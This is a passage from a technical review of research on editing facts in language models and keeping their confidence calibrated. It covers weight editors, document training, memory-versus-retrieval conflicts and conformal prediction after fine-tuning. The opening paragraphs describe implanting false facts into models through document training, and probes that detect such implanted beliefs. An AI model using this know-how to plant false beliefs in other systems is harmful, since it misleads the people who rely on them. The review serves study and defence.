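The researchers also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied the probes to the implanted facts. After document training or prompting, these probes classified most of the new facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, still classified most of the implanted facts as false. It missed only the most plausible facts that the models had learned from documents.

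The comparison isn't entirely fair to weight editing. AlphaEdit links one subject to one short answer, while these facts were stories several paragraphs long. The researchers had to cut each story into single sentences, and sentences short enough for AlphaEdit often lost the context that connected them. Adding more rewrites of each sentence did not help. Document training also used far more data, about 20 million tokens per fact.

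The edited model apparently learned some new facts without fully revising its account of what it could know. These facts concerned events after its original training data ended. When asked about them, the original model declined to answer 50% of the time, citing its knowledge cutoff. After training on thousands of documents about the event, the model still declined 20% of the time for the same reason.

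The researchers also asked models what false information they had recently learned. With plain document training, some models named the right topic, but they named it about as often when asked about recently learned true information. They were probably mentioning a topic that training had made prominent rather than showing awareness of the update. Mixing in web pages and marking the training documents with a special prefix removed nearly all of the models' ability to name the topic.

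### The old fact under the new one

Many of these weaknesses would make sense if a weight edit only covers up the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this by trying to undo edits without using the original weights. They used ROME and MEMIT to edit facts in models, for example changing the element Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They then trained a single mask, which sets some weights in the edited layer to zero and keeps the rest, to undo 3,000 different edits, and tested it on 1,700 others.

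On the unseen edits, the old answer was more likely than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases with the mask, depending on the model and editor, and in 0% to 7% without it. The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights. The mask could not have memorised the old answers to facts outside its training set, so the model must still have held them.

The old answer can become more likely without becoming the model's top prediction, so the researchers also checked whether the top prediction matched the original model's. It did in 60% to 78% of cases. In the others, the model may have lost the old fact, or the mask may have damaged something else. General language ability mostly stayed close to its level before masking.

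The researchers explain the result through attention. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal about the subject, and later layers attend to it so heavily that they stop retrieving the original fact by other routes. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits seem to depend on this mechanism.

Their figures also show that the resulting confidence varies widely. In GPT-2 XL, the unedited model gave the original answers an average probability of 4.5%, while the edited model gave the new answers 87% after ROME and 61% after MEMIT. In Llama 3.2, the probability rose roughly five- to eightfold but stayed at or below 0.02%. An edit can therefore make the new answer much more probable than the old one and still leave it improbable.

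Suppression is one possible explanation for the results on rewording and choice. A new phrasing or a list of options could weaken the strong signal, and a passage about the old answer could reactivate the route that the signal had blocked. The model would then be uncertain between the two answers or return to the old one. The masking experiments did not test this, and they did not include AlphaEdit or RLEdit.

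Because the edit suppresses the old answer but leaves it in the model's stored knowledge, confidence in the new answer is also a poor guide to what the model knows. High probability on the edited prompt reflects the strength of the new signal. A better estimator might detect the conflict between the old and new answers. Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguished edited from unedited facts by a model's internal states, so those states contain at least some of the information needed.

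### Editing in a range of answers

SoftEdit, a method introduced by Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, lets the developer specify how likely each of several answers should be. For example, it might teach a model to give one answer 60% of the time, another 30% and a third 10%. An ordinary edit, which is meant to make one answer as likely as possible, is the special case in which that answer gets 100%.

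SoftEdit stores a small weight change for each edit and leaves the original weights unchanged. The change affects only the parts of the model's last layer that produce tokens in the listed answers. For each new question, the system finds the most similar edited question. If the two are close enough and a small language model classifies them as paraphrases, the system applies the stored change while answering.

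It learns each change by minimizing

L = L_align + λ_gen × (L_gen + λ_loc × L_loc)

L_align measures how far the model's probabilities for the first tokens of the answers are from their targets, using KL divergence, and also trains the model to complete each answer correctly. L_gen helps the probabilities stay in proportion when the question changes slightly:

L_gen = Σ p_i p_j × ‖J_i − J_j‖²

Here p_i is the target probability of answer i, and J_i describes how its probability changes as the model's internal state moves. The term is small when the probabilities of likely answers rise and fall together. L_loc keeps the edit from spreading too far. It adds a sentence that states one of the answers and trains the model to give that answer with probability 1, so the model still responds to clear evidence.

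Qiu and colleagues tested three language models on ProtoQA, a set of commonsense questions with many acceptable answers, using the votes of human respondents as targets. They scored agreement with the target from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. In Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Related questions with different targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
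| AlphaEdit | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| AlphaEdit with the full range of answers | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| SoftEdit | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Giving AlphaEdit the full range of answers helped only slightly, so most of SoftEdit's advantage comes from how it learns, stores and applies the change. SoftEdit can also adjust only a model's confidence. On 2,000 questions that models already answered correctly but with the wrong probabilities, it improved the probabilities and preserved accuracy.

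To correct miscalibrated edits, Qiu and colleagues' method would need a target probability for each answer. Votes measure how often people give an answer, not how likely it is to be true. When updating a model with the name of a new chief executive, the developer would have to decide how much probability to leave on the old name, perhaps by checking how often the source is up to date. The model would then repeat that confidence without checking for itself whether it knew the fact. Qiu and colleagues did not test such factual updates, or whether the model's stated confidence changed along with its answer probabilities.

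Although SoftEdit stores its changes separately, it also affected answers to unrelated questions. The three language models kept their original answers to only 69% to 77% of the unrelated questions they had answered correctly before editing.

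## A thousand edits and the facts that were not edited

The editing experiments so far concern facts that an edit was meant to change. For other facts, the usual test checks only whether the model still gives its old answers. In many products, however, a search tool retrieves documents and puts them before the question. If a document contradicts the answer the model would give from memory, the model has to choose between them. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, asked whether a thousand edits change how a model makes this choice on facts that nobody edited.

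### Memory against a document

To choose well, a model needs enough self-knowledge to resist a false claim about something it knows well and to accept one more readily where its memory is weak. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports this behavior in five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model answered 450 questions about subjects ranging from obscure to famous, and after each answer it read a sentence that contradicted it. Wikipedia page views served as a rough measure of how often a model had seen each subject in training. Each time page views nearly tripled, the odds that the model would switch to the new answer fell by 31% to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick switched for 85% of the obscure subjects and 54% of the famous ones.

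The pattern mostly disappeared when the models had not already given an answer. If the contradicting sentence came before the question, four of the five models followed it almost every time, no matter how famous the subject was.

Whether a model follows a document or its own memory also depends on how the document is worded. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B false statements about the colours of familiar objects. The model followed the false claim in 90% of cases when the text said the grass was "definitely" purple, and in 14% when the text called it an unverified rumour.

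A model that weighs its memory against a document needs both self-knowledge and a judgement of the document, so confidence in the remembered answer is not enough. The model may have good reason to be sure who ran a company when its training ended, and still be right to follow a document reporting that the person resigned last week.

### Measuring the choice

Anand compared two fixed answers to each question: the one the unedited model gave from memory, and an alternative. With a document in the prompt, the measure is

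M = log P(alternative) − log P(remembered answer)

Suppose a model's stored answer is that an airline is based in Lisbon, but a document gives Madrid. If the model assigns Lisbon a probability of 60% and Madrid 20%, M is log(0.2 / 0.6), or −1.1, and the stored answer is more likely. If the two probabilities are reversed, M is +1.1 and the document's answer is more likely. The question, the document and both answers stay the same before and after editing, so any change in M comes from a change in the model.

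Each question came with four documents:

- one that agrees with the model's memory
- one that presents the alternative as a genuine update
- one that states the alternative as a plain claim, which is false
- one that states the alternative with an unsupported appeal to authority.

Anand kept the results for the four separate, because a model that simply became more gullible would do better on genuine updates and worse on false claims, and an average would hide both changes. The three contradicting documents name the same alternative and differ only in wording. Because the model cannot check a document's claim, a good decision means responding sensibly to how the document presents it.

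The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1,000 edits from CounterFact, a standard collection of false facts for testing editors. None of the test questions shared a subject with any edit. From 500 candidates, Anand kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently under three different prompts. Almost any later change to the model will look like a loss on facts chosen because it did especially well on them, so the result depends on comparisons with models altered in other ways.

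Edits are likely to do the least harm to answers about other subjects. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small models on two sets of artificial facts and edited them with ROME. After an edit, the models kept their original answers to only 17% to 57% of other questions about the same subject. They kept at least 99% of their answers to questions about other subjects that involved the same type of relation, such as employer or birthplace. In the more realistic set of facts, the side effects were larger for subjects with many connections, so editing a fact about a famous person is probably riskier than editing one about an obscure engineer.

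The average of M over all the questions was misleading. In a pilot with LoRA, the average moved by 2.7 towards memory while the median moved by 6.1, because large shifts in the other direction cancelled much of the change in the average. The clearest change was in the spread, as the standard deviation fell from 12.1 to 5.6. Before editing, the model relied on its memory much more strongly for some facts than for others, and after editing these differences were smaller.

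### Ranking decisions by confidence

An update does harm if a large margin in favour of one source no longer indicates a good decision, because a product that passes doubtful cases to a person relies on the margin to identify them. A narrower spread does no harm by itself. If an update halved every value of M, each decision would stay the same, and so would their order from strongest to weakest.

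A risk-coverage curve measures this. It is built by sorting the answers from most to least confident, accepting only the first, then the first two, and so on, and recording the error rate each time. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these error rates, and lower is better.

If two of four answers are right, overall accuracy is 50% however the answers are ranked, but the area depends on the ranking. If the right answers rank highest, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, and the area is 0.21. If the wrong ones rank highest, the rates are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the area is 0.79.

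AURC also rises when a model makes more mistakes. If one right answer is ranked above three wrong ones, the ranking is perfect, but AURC is 0.48. A rise in AURC can therefore reflect more errors, a worse ranking or both. Anand ranked decisions by the size of M, regardless of which source it favoured.

### The effect of a thousand edits

Anand's clearest case is a LoRA with cautious settings, trained on one edit at a time. After 1,000 edits, the model scored 62.75% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same as before the edits. The spread of M on plain false claims had fallen by 36%, and AURC had risen by 0.107. Random changes of matched size to the same layers raised AURC by 0.005.

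Among the quarter of decisions with the largest margins, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% after the edits. This rise was about three times the rise over all decisions, so the ranking of decisions by margin had also become worse. The model's expected calibration error on MMLU barely changed, from 0.296 before the edits to 0.299 after, so an ordinary calibration check would not have revealed the decline.

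MEMIT had almost the same effect on AURC at a small cost in general knowledge. The table shows the main comparisons after 1,000 edits.

| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Spread of M (before = 1) | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
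| LoRA, aggressive settings | 61.00 | 39.2 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Random noise, most severe | 37.25 | 26.0 | – | 0.088 |

The cautious LoRA made the model rely more heavily on its memory (a median shift of −8.5), while MEMIT made it somewhat more likely to follow documents (+1.7). Simply telling the model to trust documents more, or less, would therefore not correct both shifts.

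The effect also appeared with reworded questions, with a second dataset, and with test questions that shared neither subject nor relation with the edits. When Anand applied the same 1,000 edits to another model, Mistral 7B, in three different orders, AURC rose by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. Each rise is more than ten times the largest from random noise, so the effect on Mistral is real, but three runs that differ more than threefold are too few to estimate its usual size.

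### Whether this is ordinary damage

Repeated editing was already known to damage models in general. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied edits one after another and found that most methods preserved a model's general abilities for fewer than 20 edits. After 10,000 edits, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. If the poorer choices between memory and documents also result from this damage, a developer could detect them with a standard benchmark, without a separate test.

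Anand's main evidence against this comes from random changes at five levels of severity. The most severe cut the MMLU score to 37% but raised AURC by less than MEMIT did, even though MEMIT left the MMLU score at 60.5%. Judged by MMLU, editing harms these choices far more than its general damage would suggest.

The argument is weaker for the cautious LoRA. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The LoRA raised perplexity from 9.8 to 29.0, so it damaged the model in a way that the MMLU score did not reflect. The most severe noise produced a similar perplexity, 26.0, and raised AURC by 0.088, about four-fifths of the LoRA's effect. The unchanged MMLU score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the scores are multiples of 0.25%, which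 suggests a test of 400 questions, and a score on a test that size can easily be off by two points or more.

In another control, Anand repeated the aggressive LoRA training with the answers shuffled among the facts. After 100 edits, the spread of M had shrunk to 0.45 of its original size, compared with 0.49 after the real edits. Anand concluded that the narrowing in this case came from the fine-tuning procedure and had little to do with the facts. The published list of tested models includes no shuffled version of the cautious LoRA, so the same explanation can't be ruled out there.

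MEMIT provides the better evidence because it barely raised perplexity and Anand compared it with random noise that left the model slightly worse on both MMLU (56.5%) and perplexity (12.4). MEMIT reduced the spread on plain false claims to 0.62 of its original size, while the noise left it at about 0.99 (95% interval for the difference, 0.28 to 0.45). MEMIT also narrowed the spread more than noise did on the other two contradicting documents, but the difference was not clear on the document that agreed with memory.

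This shows that an edit differs from random noise, but not that the loss is separate from the damage that editing eventually causes, which isn't random either. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broke a model's weight matrices down into independent components and found that its general abilities depend heavily on the few strongest ones. They then applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds. Performance held steady for about ten rounds, then fell quickly, and had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth. By then, the strongest components pointed in directions nearly unrelated to their original ones.

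Anand's 1,000 edits, made on a different model, correspond to round ten, just before the fall. The poorer choices might be an early sign of the same process, appearing before the answers to multiple-choice questions begin to change.

*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes how damage can build up unseen as the slight shifts that each edit causes for other subjects, as in the formula for ROME, add up. Suppose each of 1,000 edits shifts the internal signal for some untouched fact by 0.01. The total is about 0.3 if the shifts point in random directions, because they mostly cancel, but 10 if they all point the same way. Cao and colleagues measured this interference on the edited facts and found that it grew with the number of edits. Editing success dropped sharply once the interference passed a certain level. A measure like M, which records the distance between two answers, would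 show the build-up before any answer changed.

Anand's study of individual layers is consistent with this picture of many small effects. MEMIT changes five weight matrices, and Anand saved the changes and applied them to the original model in different combinations. All five changes together reduced the spread to 0.62 of its original size, and leaving out any one undid about half of that reduction. Any one change alone left the spread between 0.97 and 1.03 of its original size, so a developer who checked the layers one by one would not have found the problem.

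Shih and colleagues traced much of the effect of a document's wording to a direction in the model's activations that reflected how authoritative a claim sounded. Pushing Qwen2.5-7B's activations far along this direction at a single layer raised the share of weakly worded false claims it followed from 14% to 76%. They also swapped the naturally occurring values along this direction between strongly and weakly worded prompts. Swapping them at one layer had less effect, but swapping them over eight layers reproduced 30% to 68% of the wording's effect, depending on the model. An edit could therefore change how a model responds to a document's wording without damaging its self-knowledge. In Anand's test, though, all the plain false claims used the same wording, so the spread between them must come mainly from the facts and the two answers. That makes the narrower spread better evidence of a loss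 of self-knowledge than the rise in AURC.

### Distorted representations

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, offer an explanation of how an edit can reach facts about other subjects. They trained a small model on 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, with facts such as which entity lies two steps clockwise from another. The model's internal representations of the entities came to form rings too. The researchers then edited single facts with ROME and measured the distortion as

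R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

D is a table of the distances between the representations of every pair of entities, and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. R is 0 if no distance changes and 1 if every distance doubles.

The damage depended on how far the new answer was from the old one. When an edit moved the answer by one step along the ring, R was about 2, and accuracy on facts about the other rings fell by about 2 points. When it moved the answer by two steps, R was about 21 and accuracy fell by about 67 points. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by 22 points on average. Across edits, the distortion accounted for 90% of the variation in how much accuracy fell.

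The effect was milder in a larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to its knowledge of the calendar, for example that the month eight months after January is August. The further the new answers were from the true ones, the more the model's ring of months lost its shape and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. They consider this strong evidence that the distortion causes the damage, but don't claim to have proved it.

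Anand's edited Qwen can't have been distorted as much as the small model, because its MMLU score hardly changed. A slighter distortion might change the gap between two answers without changing which one ranks first, which would narrow the spread of M but leave the MMLU score nearly the same. Anand did not measure distortion, and Nishi and colleagues did not test choices between memory and documents, so the link between distortion and the spread of M is a guess.

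Newer editors could help settle whether the two kinds of harm are separate, because they prevent much of the general damage. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that applies edits one at a time but, under certain conditions, gives the same result as computing them all together. In theory, this keeps the weights within a fixed bound, whereas with older methods they can keep growing as edits accumulate. After 10,000 edits with this method, Qwen3-8B scored 70.5% on MMLU, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that scores on general language tasks fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other editors, while its own method lasted for all 20,877. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports largely stable scores up to 30,000 edits for three editors, including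 RLEdit and UltraEdit.

Anand tested none of these editors. If models edited with them still chose badly between memory and documents, the loss would be clearly separate from general collapse.

### Answering from retrieved documents

Anand built a small search system to test whether M predicts anything in practice. For each question, the collection held a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, along with 600 irrelevant documents. The system retrieved three documents per question and gave the same three to every version of the model, so differences in accuracy came from the model alone.

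Anand chose questions that the unedited model could answer without any documents, but it answered only 59.2% correctly when every question came with all three competing documents. After 1,000 edits, accuracy was 45.4% with MEMIT and 47.1% with the cautious LoRA, and the edited models followed a misleading document on most questions. The drop of 12 to 14 points shows that the harm extends beyond the two-answer comparison. However, the test was much harder than ordinary use, and a product that retrieves mostly reliable documents would probably lose less accuracy.

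Anand reports that the rise in AURC correctly ranked five versions of the model by their accuracy in this test. It can't separate versions that are close in accuracy. The cautious LoRA had the slightly larger rise in AURC and the slightly higher accuracy. If the test used the same 174 questions, the two versions differ by only three answers.

Predicting which questions an edited model would get wrong was even harder. For the cautious LoRA, the value of M after editing predicted failures with an AUC of 0.70, while the model's confidence before the edits was nearly useless at 0.52. For MEMIT, the earlier confidence was the better predictor at 0.60, and M was no better than chance at 0.51. A developer could use the measure to decide whether to release an edited model, but not to decide which of its answers to check.

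### Perfect edits in a ruined model

Anand also found that several common set-ups destroyed the model. After 1,000 edits, three of the five pairings of model and editor scored about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing among four options would give: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.25%) and the aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.25%). In all three, edit success was still 100%, and results on the usual test of unrelated facts looked normal. In the search test, the version of Qwen edited with AlphaEdit answered 2.9% of the questions correctly.

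An editing method can score perfectly on a ruined model because the test often checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. A strong enough association between a name and an answer is enough to pass. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* shows how crude that association can be. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93% of ordinary prompts on one dataset, but also to 72% of prompts that asked what the answer was not. Zhang and colleagues point out that an editing method can score well on tests of unrelated facts by failing to change the model at all. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) proposes measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed instead of counting unchanged answers.

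These editors may not always collapse after this many edits. To save time, Anand used 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect existing knowledge. The smaller sample may have made both editors less stable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, AlphaEdit did not collapse completely until 8,000 edits. Details that a developer might consider harmless also changed the outcome. AlphaEdit left Qwen at 27.5% after 1,000 edits, but at 51.75% when the same edits were applied in a different order and at 57.5% when they were applied in batches of 200 instead of 100.

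## Confidence thresholds under repeated fine-tuning

Anand's edits made the ranking of a model's confidence scores less reliable. A threshold that decides which answers reach the user can fail even when the ranking stays the same, because it was fitted to an earlier version of the model. Conformal prediction chooses the threshold with a statistical guarantee, and researchers can measure how far an update breaks that guarantee.

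### A set of answers that should contain the right one

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. The developer decides how often the set should contain the right answer, typically 90% of the time. The share of sets that do contain it is the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure, which needs the model's probabilities and some questions with known answers that played no part in training:

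1. Give each possible answer a score that is high when the model finds the answer unlikely. A common choice is one minus the answer's probability.
2. Calculate the score of the correct answer to each held-out question, and sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. With n held-out questions, take the score at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new question, include every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

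With 99 held-out questions, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. The score of a new question's correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among these scores, so it has a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. This assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning it could just as well have been one of them, and that the same model scores them all.

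The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is uninformative, because random scores produce sets that contain most of the possible answers and so include the right one often enough. Good self-knowledge makes the sets small when the model knows the answer and large when it doesn't. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with LLaMA-13B on exam questions in 16 subjects. Coverage was close to 90% in every subject. When a set contained only one answer, that answer was right much more often than the model's answers overall.

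A confidence threshold fitted on one set of questions can fail on another. When Kumar and colleagues fitted a threshold on high school computer science questions and used it on business ethics questions, coverage was only about 83%. Updating the model can cause the same failure even if the questions stay the same.

### How an update can shrink the set

Suppose the threshold admits every answer with a probability of at least 15%, and an update changes a model's probabilities for one question as follows:

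| Answer | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% |
| B (correct) | 30% | 11% |
| C | 12% | 5% |
| D | 8% | 4% |

The set contains A and B before the update and only A afterwards. The model's top answer is A both times, which is wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change. But the set no longer contains the correct answer, B. If this happens on 10 of 100 questions, coverage falls from 90% to 80% while accuracy stays the same.

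In this example, the top answer always has a probability of at least 25%, so it is always in the set and coverage can't fall below accuracy. Coverage falls only on questions that the model answers wrongly. Before the update, the set for these questions held two answers, so the user could see that the first might be wrong, but after the update it holds only the same wrong answer.

### Coverage after a series of updates

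Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured coverage while using LoRA to fine-tune five models on one task after another: two Pythia models, Llama-3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. Each model went through eight sequences of tasks. Seven used classification or multiple-choice questions. These included two sequences of language-understanding benchmarks (GLUE and SuperGLUE), moves from general questions to law or medicine, and exam subjects of increasing difficulty. The eighth moved from general questions to writing code.

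Shihab and colleagues report that, over the seven classification sequences, models lost on average 3.4 times as much coverage as accuracy, although their average losses (20.6 points of coverage and 5.4 of accuracy) give a ratio closer to 3.8. Of the five models, Llama-3 8B lost the most coverage (24.6 points) and the least accuracy (4.0). In the most striking case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting level. One possible reason is that larger models give sharper probabilities, so a small change to the weights can greatly reduce the probability of a second-choice answer without affecting the first.

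The most detailed results come from a single run of Pythia-1.4B on GLUE. One GLUE task, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After one round of fine-tuning on an unrelated task, classifying text as positive or negative, coverage on MNLI dropped from 0.87 to 0.34, while accuracy changed by only two points.

This drop is less alarming than it looks, because the model couldn't do the task even before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on MNLI was then 30%, and random guessing among the three labels would score 33%. At first its sets must have contained most of the labels, as they should when a model is guessing. After fine-tuning, coverage was only slightly above accuracy, so the sets seldom contained the correct label unless it was the model's first choice. The update made the model overconfident about its guesses, which is a failure of self-knowledge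 but doesn't show what happens to facts that a model knows.

On two other tasks in this run, where guessing would score 50%, the model started with accuracies of 39% and 49%. It started with 80% accuracy at judging sentiment. Coverage on the sentiment task was between 0.89 and 0.91 after five of the six updates and fell to 0.75 after the other.

Coverage also recovered during the run without any repair. Averaged over the six tasks, it was 67% after the first update, 66% after the third and 93% after the last. This is hard to reconcile with the study's main results, which list an average loss of 15 points for the same model at the end of the same sequence, especially since repeated runs usually differed by only 1 to 3 points. Even if coverage above 90% counts as an error, the final figures in this run are only about 7 points off on average. The temporary collapses are clear, but the average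 lasting loss is uncertain.

The sequences that depend most on factual knowledge show a similar pattern. Models lost 19 points of coverage on both the medical questions and the exam subjects, compared with 4 to 5 points of accuracy.

Coverage can fall this far even without further training. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models, changing only the numerical precision of the weights and the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities sharper or flatter. In one test on difficult exam questions, coverage was 90.2% when they fitted the threshold under the same settings used in the test. With thresholds fitted under other settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%. The effect varied widely, and on some datasets coverage rose above its target.

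Changing the temperature doesn't alter the order in which a model ranks its answers. Coverage can therefore fall sharply even when the model's knowledge and its ranking of the options for each question haven't changed.

### Shifting scores

Shihab and colleagues looked for the cause of the lost coverage in the Pythia run. For every task and update, they measured the changes in coverage and accuracy, and how far the scores of the correct answers had moved. They measured this movement with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap, across all scores t, between the old and new shares of correct answers that score at or below t. This distance explained 89% of the variance in coverage change, and the change in accuracy explained 18%.

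The 89% is partly built into the measure. Coverage is simply F at the threshold q, so

|F_old(q) − F_new(q)| ≤ max over t of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|

If 90% of correct answers scored below the threshold before an update and 60% do afterwards, the coverage loss is 30 points and the distance is at least 0.30. A strong relationship between the two is therefore expected. It shows that scores near the threshold moved substantially, but not why fine-tuning moved them. The 18% is more useful in practice because it means a developer can't estimate lost coverage from lost accuracy. But it comes from a run in which accuracy on several tasks was already near chance and couldn't fall much further.

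Methods designed to prevent forgetting did not prevent most of the coverage loss, which suggests that forgetting is not its main cause. Shihab and colleagues tested ten such methods on the sequence that mixed several kinds of task, using Llama-3 8B. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 8.3 points and coverage by 33.1 points. Mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data preserved accuracy best, reducing the loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points. With the other nine methods, coverage fell by 22.9 to 30.2 points.

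Preventing forgetting removed up to four-fifths of the accuracy loss but at most a third of the coverage loss. One of the ten methods, Learning without Forgetting, keeps a model's outputs close to those of its earlier version, much like the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts. The model trained with it still lost 27.9 points of coverage, which is evidence against such a penalty also preserving probability-based confidence. But the two methods differ in their details, and this result comes from only one model on one sequence.

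### Refitting the threshold after each update

Shihab and colleagues propose a fix called calibration replay, which replaces the threshold without changing the model. For each task, the developer sets aside 200 questions with correct answers and never trains on them. After every update, the developer scores these questions with the new model and calculates a new threshold for each task. In the classification sequences, this reduced the average coverage loss from 20.6 points to about 1.5.

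They compared it with several alternatives on the mixed sequence with Llama-3 8B:

| Method | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| One threshold per task, 200 examples each | 1.8 |
| One threshold per task, 1,000 fresh examples each | 1.1 |

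Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores for the possible answers by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses the T that makes the correct answers to held-out questions most likely overall. This doesn't change the answers' ranking, so it doesn't change accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest way to correct neural networks' confidence and often the most effective.

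Temperature scaling would work in the earlier example. With T = 2, the updated probabilities of 80%, 11%, 5% and 4% become about 54%, 20%, 14% and 12%, so the correct answer rises from 11% to 20%, passes the 15% threshold and returns to the prediction set. But a single T sharpens or flattens all of a task's probabilities together, and the T that fits them best on average may not put 90% of the correct answers above the old threshold.

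A pooled threshold guarantees 90% coverage only on average across the tasks. If a product handles equal numbers of legal and medical questions, a pooled threshold might give 98% coverage on the legal ones and 82% on the medical ones, which still averages 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme case, in which the prediction sets always contain the right answer for a group that makes up 90% of people and never contain it for the other 10%. Shihab and colleagues prove that the more a task differs from the mixture, the larger its shortfall in coverage can be.

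Separate thresholds require the product to identify which task each question belongs to. A general assistant receives questions without task labels and could apply the wrong threshold. The pooled method avoids this problem and recovered more than four-fifths of the lost coverage, so it might be the better choice for a general assistant.

The small error that remains after calibration replay is probably due to chance. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of held-out questions a developer might draw, so coverage with any particular set will be slightly higher or lower. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, coverage is typically between 88% and 92% with 1,000 held-out examples. Their formula gives a range of about 86% to 94% with 200. In the experiments, the error was 4.8 points with 50 examples per task and 0.6 points with 1,000.

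Shihab and colleagues also say their method needs far less storage than mixing old examples into training, with 1,600 examples for eight tasks compared with roughly 100,000. Their own settings don't support this comparison, because each task had 10,000 training examples, so storing 1% of them for eight tasks would take only 800. The method saves computation instead, since refitting a threshold requires no training.

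### What restored coverage leaves out

Shihab and colleagues conclude that the thresholds were out of date and that the models had not irreparably lost any ability. The recovery in coverage can't show this, because refitting a threshold restores coverage no matter how good or bad the scores are. If fine-tuning had destroyed a model's ability to tell likely answers from unlikely ones, the new sets would still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but they would include nearly every option. Comparing set sizes before and after would distinguish an outdated threshold from lost self-knowledge, but the study reports only coverage.

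The method also depends on a fixed list of possible answers, which code-writing doesn't have, so Shihab and colleagues devised a substitute for that sequence. They sampled 32 programs per problem, kept the ones to which the model assigned the highest probability, and counted a success if at least one of those passed the tests. Llama-3 8B lost 25 points by this measure, and refitting reduced the loss to 2 points. The guarantee doesn't apply here, because the correct solution is not exchangeable with the programs that the model samples.

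Even for multiple-choice questions, the guarantee requires labelled examples that resemble the questions users will ask. Updates that teach new facts make this requirement harder to meet. Suppose one held-out question is about a company's chief executive, and the company then appoints a new one. The updated model gives the new name, but the stored label still has the old one. Scoring the model against outdated labels would raise the threshold and so admit more outdated answers. The developer has to correct the labels as well as refit the threshold.

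*ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the method to detecting phishing, recommends collecting new held-out examples after every update and recalculating the threshold before deploying the updated model. Using new examples is safer when the questions change over time. Reusing the same 200 examples is valid as long as they stay out of training and still resemble what users ask.

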